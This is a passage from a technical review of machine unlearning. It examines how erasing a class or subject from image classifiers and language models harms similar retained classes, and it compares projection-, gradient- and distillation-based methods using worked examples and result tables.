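Removing dogs from the mammals in Tiny-ImageNet, using a vision transformer, gave similar results. Accuracy on the other mammals fell from 95.0% to 91.3% with the two-stage method, to 37.3% with DELETE and to 16.6% with gradient ascent. The two-stage method did worse on photographs of faces, where the removed and adjacent images differed only in whether the person was young or wore glasses. The model still recognised 25.5% of the removed test images, and adjacent accuracy fell from 89.9% to 75.1%.

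The method requires identifying which retained images are adjacent to the removed ones, which can be done using the families in CIFAR-100. A model owner without such families could use the features. Cheng and colleagues listed the 20 nearest retained images for each removed image, then treated the 10% of retained images that appeared most often in these lists as adjacent. This worked about as well as using the families. Mislabelling a fifth of the adjacent images as non-adjacent, or the reverse, also did little harm.

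### Erasing shared directions and random ones

A cleaner test of overlap inside classifiers comes from projection, which erases chosen directions from the features and leaves the network's weights alone. Cai, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, consider the removal of two or more classes and ask what it costs to make them indistinguishable from one another. A projection must then erase every direction that separates their average features. The cost is the average squared change in the retained classes' scores. If the retained features are equally strong in every direction, the lowest possible cost is

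Σ ‖P w(r)‖²

where the sum runs over the retained classes r, w(r) is a class's weight vector, and P keeps only the part of it that lies in the erased directions.

In the three-feature example, the cat and dog photographs differ only in snout length. Erasing that feature makes them indistinguishable and leaves the truck class unchanged, since its weight on snouts is 0. Cat and truck differ mostly in fur and metal, which the dog class also uses, so erasing the difference between them removes 2.24 of the dog vector's total squared length of 3.

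Cai and colleagues compared this kind of prediction with the measured harm on collections of objects, faces and voices. The prediction accounted for between 93% and 100% of the variation. Erasing the same number of random directions did far less harm, so the harm came from which directions they erased rather than how many.

The close fit is largely expected, because scores are linear in the features and the formula is little more than the arithmetic of the final layer. The prediction also ranked the actual accuracy losses well where the overlap was greatest, with a rank correlation of 0.92, which is more informative. Loss maximisation, however, changes the extractor's weights and isn't limited to a fixed projection, so it might avoid the shared directions or do damage well beyond them.

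### Six language models with different degrees of separation

All of these experiments start with an already trained model. Wybitul and colleagues instead varied how far a model separates the removed subject from the rest, while keeping the data and the unlearning methods the same. They trained six language models with 254 million weights each on English Wikipedia, then unlearned biology, which made up about 3.7% of the text.

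To separate biology from the rest, they used Selective Gradient Masking, a training procedure that reserves a small part of the network for one subject. In each layer, the reserved part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in the feed-forward block. The procedure treats three kinds of text differently:

- On biology articles, training updates only the reserved part.
- On a random tenth of the other articles, it switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
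- On the remaining articles, it trains the whole network as usual.

Wybitul and colleagues applied this procedure to the six models for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps. To check whether it had worked, they used Zhao and colleagues' entanglement score and two other measures of the distance between groups of features. On all three measures, the features of biology text moved further from those of the other text as the share of masked steps grew, with the largest change between 40% and 60%. As a control, they measured the separation between two groups of non-biology articles, which also grew, but only a quarter to a third as much.

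They applied three unlearning methods to every model. Weighted gradient ascent trains on retained text while performing gradient ascent on the biology text, and multiplies the loss on each token by p^0.1, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. This weight is close to 1 for tokens the model predicts confidently and falls to 0.4 when p reaches 0.0001, so the ascent weakens as the model forgets. Weight-divergence regularisation trains on retained text while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values, and never uses the biology text. The third method, RMU, misdirects the activations on the removed text.

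A fair comparison needs equal forgetting. Wybitul and colleagues tried four to six settings per method, with five random seeds each, and compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. At that point, the typical probability of the correct next token is a third lower than before. The cost is the rise in loss on the retained text:

| Method | Cost in the least separated model, relative to the most separated ones |
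|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as high |
| RMU | About 4 times as high |
| Weight-divergence regularisation | About 1.3 times as high |

Weighted ascent gave the clearest result. The three models with the most masking formed one group and the other three formed another, as they had in the measures of separation. For weight-divergence regularisation, the differences were within the standard errors. A weak effect is perhaps to be expected, since the method doesn't target biology. For RMU, the side effects were tiny in every model, and the model with 20% masking did about as well as the most separated ones, contrary to the expected order.

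Wybitul and colleagues also measured the damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science, subjects close to biology that none of the methods trained on. Weighted ascent again did about four times as much damage to the least separated model. Weight-divergence regularisation ranked the models in the same order as before, but with overlapping errors, and RMU gave no clear order.

This is a much better test than a correlation, because the same articles and methods produced different amounts of damage in different models. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may have changed more than entanglement. The procedure is designed to concentrate a subject in a small part of the network, so a method might do less harm simply because the weights it needs to change are all in one place. The six models also provide weaker evidence of a steady relationship than their number suggests,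 because there is only one at each level of masking and they fall into two groups.

It is uncertain how well the result carries over to image classifiers. Unlike classes, subjects of text have no labels of their own in the output, and an article on chemistry may contain a good deal of biology. An image classifier can drop a class mostly through changes to its final layer, so entangled features might matter less.

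The evidence that overlap causes the losses in classifiers is therefore good but incomplete. Overlap does make projection more damaging to retained classes, and the linear models explain why it should do the same for gradient ascent and random labels. In trained networks, however, the largest measured losses are on images that share the removed images' label, so much of that loss could come from the shared label rather than from resemblance. Masked training of the kind that Wybitul and colleagues used for biology should also be possible on CIFAR-10, with dogs as the removed class. Nobody has tried this yet, so we can only guess how much accuracy cats lose because they resemble dogs.

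## Limiting the damage to what the removed class does not share

If removing dogs makes a model less accurate on cats because cats resemble dogs, the removal method should change only the features that cats and other retained classes don't need. Some methods attempt this by finding and deleting directions in feature space that matter mainly for the removed class. Others restrict how the weights may change, or choose training targets that disturb the retained classes less.

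### Selectivity

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, define a score for how well a method confines its damage. They compute it separately at each layer:

selectivity = (AUC before − AUC after) − (retained accuracy before − retained accuracy after)

Both quantities come from linear probes on that layer's features. One probe is trained to distinguish images of the removed class from all retained images. Its AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that it ranks a random removed image above a random retained one, and guessing gives 50%. The other probe is trained to distinguish the retained classes from each other.

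Suppose unlearning lowers the AUC from 98% to 88% and retained accuracy from 90% to 86%. Selectivity is then 10 − 4 = 6 points. If the AUC had stayed at 98%, selectivity would be −4 points, because the method would have harmed the retained classes without making the removed class harder to separate.

Hatami and colleagues removed the cat and dog classes from a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and scored seven existing methods, including gradient ascent, random labels, SSD and SalUn. They describe the scores as weak, near zero or negative, and show the values for each layer only in a chart. Their own method scored higher and came closer to the retrained reference. They found that several existing methods made the removed class's bias in the final layer strongly negative, which suppresses predictions of that class without changing the features.

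A score near zero is ambiguous. Logit masking, one of the seven methods, only blocks the removed class's logit at the output, so its selectivity in the hidden layers must be exactly zero. But a method that lowered both quantities by 20 points would also score zero, so the two differences need to be reported separately. A higher score also isn't always better if the goal is to match the retrained reference.

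### Subtracting the shared part

Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023), in *Deep Unlearning*, edit the weights directly, without any gradient steps. They pass a small sample of retained images and a sample of removed images through the network and collect the inputs to each layer. For each group, they then use singular value decomposition to find a set of directions at right angles to one another, and measure what share s of the inputs' total squared size lies along each direction. The importance of a direction is

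λ = αs / ((α − 1)s + 1)

With α = 1, importance equals the share. A larger α moves every importance value closer to 1. The retained and removed groups each have their own α.

Let P(retained) be the matrix that multiplies each retained direction by its importance, and P(removed) the same for the removed class. The edit subtracts the shared part and suppresses what is left:

D = P(removed) · (I − P(retained))

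W ← W (I − D)ᵀ

Two features from the earlier example, fur and long snouts, are enough to show how this works. Suppose that the retained images hardly ever show a long snout, while the dogs show both features equally:

| | Fur | Long snout |
|---|---|---|
| Share in retained images | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Importance for retained images, α = 10 | 0.999 | 0.092 |
| Share in dog images | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Importance for dogs, α = 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
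| Reduction in the weights | 0.1% | 68% |

The reduction for snouts is 0.75 × (1 − 0.092), or about 0.68. Applying this edit to the final layer of the three-feature classifier lowers the dog photograph's dog score from 1.6 to 1.05 and raises its cat score from 1.0 to 1.54, so the model labels it a cat. Fur keeps nearly all its weight, so cats and trucks are as easy to tell apart as before.

Adding horses to the retained classes raises the share of long snouts in the retained total from 1% to 10%. The importance of snouts for the retained images rises to 0.53, and the edit reduces the weights on snouts by only 36%. The dog photograph then scores 1.31 for dog and 1.28 for cat, so the model still classifies it as a dog. Raising the removed class's α from 3 to 30 increases the reduction to 46% and changes the classification to cat, but it also cuts the model's response to horses' snouts by almost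 half.

Kodge and colleagues search for the two α values that best combine high retained accuracy with low forget accuracy. They note that some classes need different values because those classes overlap more with the rest. The method needs little data. On CIFAR-10 it used 100 images per retained class and 900 of the removed class, and on ImageNet it used one image per retained class and 500 of the removed class.

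The projection method lowered accuracy on the retained classes from 94.9% to 94.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.6% to 73.6% on CIFAR-100, both with a ResNet-18, and from 80.0% to 78.5% on ImageNet with a ViT-B/16. Accuracy on the removed class was below 1% in all three tests. NegGrad+ lowered retained accuracy further, to 89.9% on CIFAR-10, 71.4% on CIFAR-100 and 73.8% on ImageNet. SSD had higher retained accuracy on ImageNet (79.9%) when it used ten times as many retained images as the projection method, but only 55.0% when it used the same number.

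### Dogs after cats, and the neighbours of the Tibetan terrier

The subtraction doesn't fully protect similar classes. After Kodge and colleagues removed the cat class from a VGG11 network trained on CIFAR-10, dogs were the only retained class that the network recognised less often. They suggest the edit removed features the network needed to recognise dogs.

They then repeated the cat removal nine times, each time leaving one retained class out of the sample used to find the retained directions. When dogs were left out, accuracy on dogs fell by 13.7 points. No other class lost more than 1.7 points when it was left out. The sample of horses, deer and other animals evidently protected some of what is used to recognize dogs, but not all of it.

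ImageNet allows a harder test because it contains 118 breeds of dog, each with its own label. Kodge and colleagues removed the Tibetan terrier and followed the five classes that the original model most often confused it with, among them the Shih Tzu and the Lhasa Apso. These are accuracies in percent:

| Network | All classes, before | Retained classes, after | Five confused classes, before | Five confused classes, after |
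|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 68.6 | 65.3 | 63.6 | 14.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.0 | 78.9 | 80.8 | 54.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 78.8 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 68.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.5 | 83.9 | 69.6 | 25.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | 73.5 | 70.3 | 67.6 | 30.4 |
| ViT-L/32 | 75.0 | 73.5 | 79.2 | 54.0 |

The ViT-B/16 lost about one point on average across the retained classes, and 26 points on the five confused classes. Those five are half a percent of the retained classes, so their loss lowers the average by only 0.13 points. This loss can't come from a shared label, unlike the damage to the other fish in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

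Using only one image per retained class may have worsened the damage, since a single photograph had to represent everything the network uses to recognise, for example, a Lhasa Apso. Kodge and colleagues don't report whether more images would have protected the five classes. They also have no ImageNet model retrained without the removed class. Such a model would probably classify the neighbouring breeds more accurately, since it would have one fewer breed to confuse them with.

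It is also unclear how much information about the removed class survives. Kodge and colleagues used membership attacks and heat maps of the image regions that influence the answer, but they did not train a linear probe. In the example with two features, the edit left 32% of the weight on snouts. A new classifier could restore the weakened signal by multiplying it by about three.

### Weaker edits in early layers

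Hatami and colleagues' own method, DAMP (Depth-Aware Modulation by Projection), also edits weights by projection, but it describes each class only by its average. It divides the network into five stages and does the following at each:

1. Average the features of each class, using the original model.
2. Find the combination of retained averages that comes closest to the removed class's average, and subtract it. What remains is the direction to suppress.
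3. Reduce the next layer's response to that direction by a fraction α.

In the three-feature example, the averages might be (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) for dogs, (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) for cats and (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) for trucks. The remaining direction is then (−0.21, 0.97, −0.09), which is almost entirely the snout feature. Deleting it completely leaves the cat and truck averages unchanged. The dog average becomes (1.02, 0.23, 0.15), which is close to the cat average scaled up by 13%.

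The fraction α depends on depth, because early layers tend to hold simple features that many classes share:

α = (2a − 1) · (stage / 5)

Here, a is the accuracy of a probe that separates removed from retained images at that stage. If a were 90%, α would be 0.16 at the first stage and 0.8 at the last. Hatami and colleagues found that weaker edits left the removed class recognisable and stronger ones harmed the retained classes.

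DAMP brought forget accuracy to zero in all their main tests. Logit masking makes a good baseline for its cost, since it also leaves fewer classes to choose from but doesn't change the network. These are retained accuracies in percent:

| Network and dataset | One class removed, masking | One class removed, DAMP | Several removed, masking | Several removed, DAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 86.8 | 86.2 | 89.4 | 83.9 |
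| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 59.8 | 59.3 | 60.0 | 60.8 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 53.5 | 52.8 | 53.5 | 52.1 |
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 90.9 | 90.3 | 93.0 | 90.3 |
| Small network, CIFAR-100 | 67.7 | 67.4 | 68.0 | 67.4 |
| Small network, Tiny-ImageNet | 55.0 | 50.4 | 54.9 | 34.7 |

The tests of removing several classes removed two on CIFAR-10 and 5% of the classes on the other datasets, with a single run each. Most losses on the retained classes were below one point after removing one class, but the small network lost 20 points after removing ten Tiny-ImageNet classes.

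The geometry may explain this, though Hatami and colleagues don't test the explanation. That network has 128 features before its final layer, and 190 classes remained. The average features of that many classes will normally span all 128 dimensions, which leaves no direction that belongs only to a removed class. The forgetting then has to come from edits to earlier layers, where classes share more. On CIFAR-100, at most 99 classes were retained, too few to span all 128 dimensions, and the loss was small.

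They describe the rule for α as having no settings to tune, but they raised α by hand in some experiments. For a vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, they added 3.0 to α at every stage. An α of 1 deletes a direction, while an α of 3 makes the layer's response to that direction twice as large and opposite in sign. Those runs therefore no longer test the idea of deleting only what the removed class doesn't share.

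The method did little cumulative damage when it removed CIFAR-10 classes one after another from the small network. After seven removals, accuracy on the remaining classes was 98.2%, compared with 97.1% for the retrained reference, 70.9% for SSD and 33.4% for gradient ascent.

DAMP needs training images of every class to compute the averages. The selectivity scores, which come from probes, are evidence that DAMP removes information from the hidden layers, but they cover only one network and one pair of classes. Hatami and colleagues acknowledge that an average may describe a class poorly if the images in that class form several clusters.

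### Erasing directions from the features

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *ESC*, work on the features themselves and use only images of the removed classes. They apply singular value decomposition to the features of those images and delete the strongest directions. If U holds the remaining directions, the new features are

h(x) ← U Uᵀ h(x)

Unlike the projection of Kodge and colleagues, ESC subtracts nothing for the retained classes, so it deletes a strong direction in the dog features even if that direction also matters for cats. A more selective variant, ESC-T, trains a mask over the individual entries of the directions. The training raises the loss only on removed images that the model still classifies correctly, and every entry of the mask is then rounded to 0 or 1.

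Lee and colleagues removed 10% of the classes from three networks and trained a linear probe on the results. The probe's accuracies on test images, in percent, were:

| Model | CIFAR-10, retained | CIFAR-10, removed | CIFAR-100, retained | CIFAR-100, removed | Tiny-ImageNet, retained | Tiny-ImageNet, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0 | 86.4 | 70.5 | 69.4 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| Retrained reference | 84.4 | 44.4 | 73.1 | 57.8 | 82.8 | 63.3 |
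| ESC | 86.6 | 8.2 | 65.7 | 0.6 | 88.9 | 0.2 |
| ESC-T | 86.1 | 25.1 | 71.9 | 8.1 | 88.8 | 0.9 |

(The paper prints 87.80 for the retrained CIFAR-100 model's removed classes, but its combined score for that model implies 57.80.)

This is much stronger probe evidence of removal than there is for the other methods. ESC's scores on the removed classes are no better than guessing and far below those of the retrained reference, so ESC is suitable for making a class unrecognisable but not for matching retraining.

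The damage to the retained classes varied. With a vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet, the probe's accuracy on these classes did not fall. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it fell by 4.8 points, and the model's own accuracy on them fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. ESC-T kept the model's accuracy at 76.7% but left more information about the removed classes in the features. Deleting too many directions also does harm. In another CIFAR-100 test, raising the share of deleted directions from 1.7% to 50% lowered the probe's combined score for forgetting and retention from 95.7 to 74.1.

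ESC leaves the feature extractor's weights unchanged and adds the projection afterwards. This protects a service that sends out features, but if a company publishes the whole network, anyone can skip the projection and read the original features.

### Updates that leave the retained activations alone

A projection can also restrict training instead of replacing it. *Machine Unlearning via Null Space Calibration* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that a layer's weight gradient is built from the layer's inputs, so an update on a dog photograph changes the weights along the directions of that photograph's inputs to the layer. If a weight vector changes by Δw, its output for a retained input x changes by Δw·x, which is zero when Δw and x are at right angles.

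Their method, UNSC, uses 256 images per class to find the directions of the retained inputs at each layer. It keeps enough directions to cover at least about 97% of their total squared size, and deletes those directions from every update:

P = I − S Sᵀ

w ← w − η P g

The projection removes the part of the gradient that lies along directions the retained classes use. Suppose those classes use only the fur feature, and the update to unlearn dogs would change the weight on fur by 0.9 and the weight on snout by 0.8. The projection removes the change to fur and keeps the change to snout.

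If the retained inputs lay entirely within the protected directions, the first layer's outputs for them wouldn't change, so neither would the second layer's inputs, and so on to the final scores. The two-stage method of Cheng and colleagues also projects gradients, but to repair neighbouring classes after they have been damaged.

UNSC trains the removed images on pseudo-labels, giving each the most probable class other than its own. Chen and colleagues report that retained accuracy then rose above the original model's. The figures are in percent:

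| Dataset | Classes removed | Original | UNSC | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 1 | 93.6 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| SVHN | 1 | 95.5 | 95.7 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 92.1 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 75.4 | 76.2 | 75.8 |

Chen and colleagues explain UNSC's accuracy gain on the retained classes by saying that pseudo-labels reassign the removed class's region of the feature space to neighbouring classes. A shirt that the model used to mistake for a coat, the removed class, can now be classified correctly. This is plausible, but most of the gain probably comes from having fewer classes to choose from, since the retrained reference model improved by similar amounts. With five CIFAR-10 classes removed, UNSC gained 2.92 points and retraining gained 2.89. Deleting the removed class's weight vector can also correct such mistakes, as it did in Singh and colleagues' experiments,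 but Chen and colleagues don't include that baseline. The gain therefore doesn't show that unlearning improved the features.

The protection isn't exact. If the activations of every retained image had stayed fixed, the shirt that the model mistook for a coat would still be labelled a coat. Test images can have components outside the directions found from 256 training images, and the update can change the model's response to those components.

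In an ablation on FashionMNIST, random labels alone reduced retained accuracy to 86.3%. Adding the projection restored it to about 93.3%, roughly the original level, and replacing random labels with pseudo-labels brought it to 95.2%. The ablation has no run with pseudo-labels and no projection, so it only partly separates these effects. That run would be informative because pseudo-labelling without projection did not harm the retained classes in Kim and colleagues' ImageNet test.

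Chen and colleagues offer membership attacks and a two-dimensional map in which the removed class's cluster scatters among its neighbours as evidence of removal, but neither is a probe. The constraint is a reason to expect traces of the class to remain, since it forbids changing a layer's response along directions that dogs share with the retained classes.

### Keeping the original model's second choices

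Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, look for better training targets instead of a restriction on the weights. Their method, DELETE, uses only images of the removed class. It starts by splitting the divergence between a target distribution p and the model's probabilities q into two parts:

KL(p ‖ q) = KL(p′ ‖ q′) + (1 − p_u) · KL(p̂ ‖ q̂)

In this formula, u is the removed class. The distributions p′ and q′ contain two probabilities, one for u and one for all other classes combined. The distributions p̂ and q̂ cover only the retained classes, rescaled to sum to 1. The first part controls forgetting, and the second controls how the model divides its remaining probability among the retained classes.

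With random labels, the second part pushes all of that probability towards one arbitrary class. DELETE sets p_u to zero and keeps the original model's relative probabilities for the rest. For the dog photograph, removing dog and rescaling the other two probabilities gives a target of 0.86 for cat and 0.14 for truck.

The effect on the features is easy to compare with that of random labels. Multiplying the pushes on the scores by the final layer's weights gives:

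| Target | Fur | Long snout | Metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | −0.89 | −0.78 | 0.89 |
| DELETE | −0.17 | −1.13 | 0.17 |

DELETE acts mostly on the snout feature, which separates dogs from cats. It acts on the fur and metal features, which separate cats from trucks, about a fifth as strongly as random labels do. It needs no retained images for this, because the original model's second-highest score already shows which other class the photograph most resembles. ERwP's distillation term also preserves the scores of the retained classes, and Local Teacher Distillation gets its targets from a small separate network.

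The targets protect neighbouring classes only as far as the labels distinguish them from the removed class. This is probably why DELETE heavily damaged recognition of the other fish in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, where all five kinds of fish shared one label. DELETE dropped that label from the targets, so nothing in them indicated that sharks and trout should still count as fish.

DELETE's loss also doesn't require the hidden features to lose information, since it depends only on output probabilities. Its targets are a softer version of pseudo-labels, which left the features almost unchanged in Kim and colleagues' experiment, so a probe would probably still recognise the removed class.

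### Flatter minima

Another approach makes the loss on the retained classes less sensitive to the unlearning update. Near a minimum, a step of length d raises the loss by roughly ½cd², where c is the curvature in the direction of the step. With d = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.05 if c is 10 but by only 0.005 if c is 1. Sharpness-aware minimisation is designed to find regions of low curvature. At each step it moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

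*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* applies this technique to the retained data. One version splits the weights into two parts and trains one for flatness on the retained data and the other for sharpness on the removed data, so it needs images from both sets. The paper reports less entanglement between the features of the two sets, but its experiments remove selected examples rather than whole classes.

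Lower entanglement is good for the retained classes, but it isn't evidence that the removed class is gone from the model's representations. If unlearning moves the dog features further from everything else, a probe can pick out dogs more easily, which would be a failure by the selectivity score.

### When both classes need the same feature

In an idealised network, erasing a class need not harm the others. Under neural collapse, the class averages are all equally far apart, so the difference between any two retained averages is at right angles to the removed class's average. Deleting the removed class's direction therefore leaves the distances between the retained averages unchanged. *POUR* builds a projection method on this geometry.

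Even then, the removed class can remain identifiable. For example, deleting the dog direction from three collapsed classes (cats, dogs and trucks) puts them on a line, with cats at 0.87, dogs at 0 and trucks at −0.87. A new classifier that scores position x as 2x − 1 for cat, 0 for dog and −2x − 1 for truck labels all three correctly.

Real classes aren't equally far apart. In the three-feature example, dogs are much closer to cats than to trucks, so deleting the whole dog direction also removes 28% of the squared distance between cats and trucks. DAMP avoids this by deleting only the part of the dog average that no combination of the cat and truck averages can reproduce. But if the retained classes also include horses, with the average (0.7, 0.9, 0.1), the three retained averages span all three features, leaving nothing for DAMP to delete. Dogs then remain recognisable by the snout unless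 that feature is deleted, which would remove it from horses too.

All of these methods trade off removing traces of the class against protecting the retained classes, but they strike different balances. UNSC protects the shared directions and leaves the traces in place. ESC deletes the removed class's strongest directions, even if other classes use them. Kodge and colleagues' α values set a compromise, which for the Tibetan terrier favoured forgetting over protecting the neighbouring breeds. Gao and colleagues' class-mean classifiers, which force the change into the features, also tended to harm the retained classes more on harder datasets.

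Matching the retrained reference means keeping the shared features, while making dogs unrecognisable means losing some of them.

How much the retained classes then lose depends on whether the model can identify them by other features. In the example, a cat without fur still differs from a truck because it contains no metal. The vision transformer in Lee and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet test apparently had plenty of other features to use, since its retained classes lost nothing. A Lhasa Apso has fewer, because most features that distinguish it from a truck or a cat also describe a Tibetan terrier.
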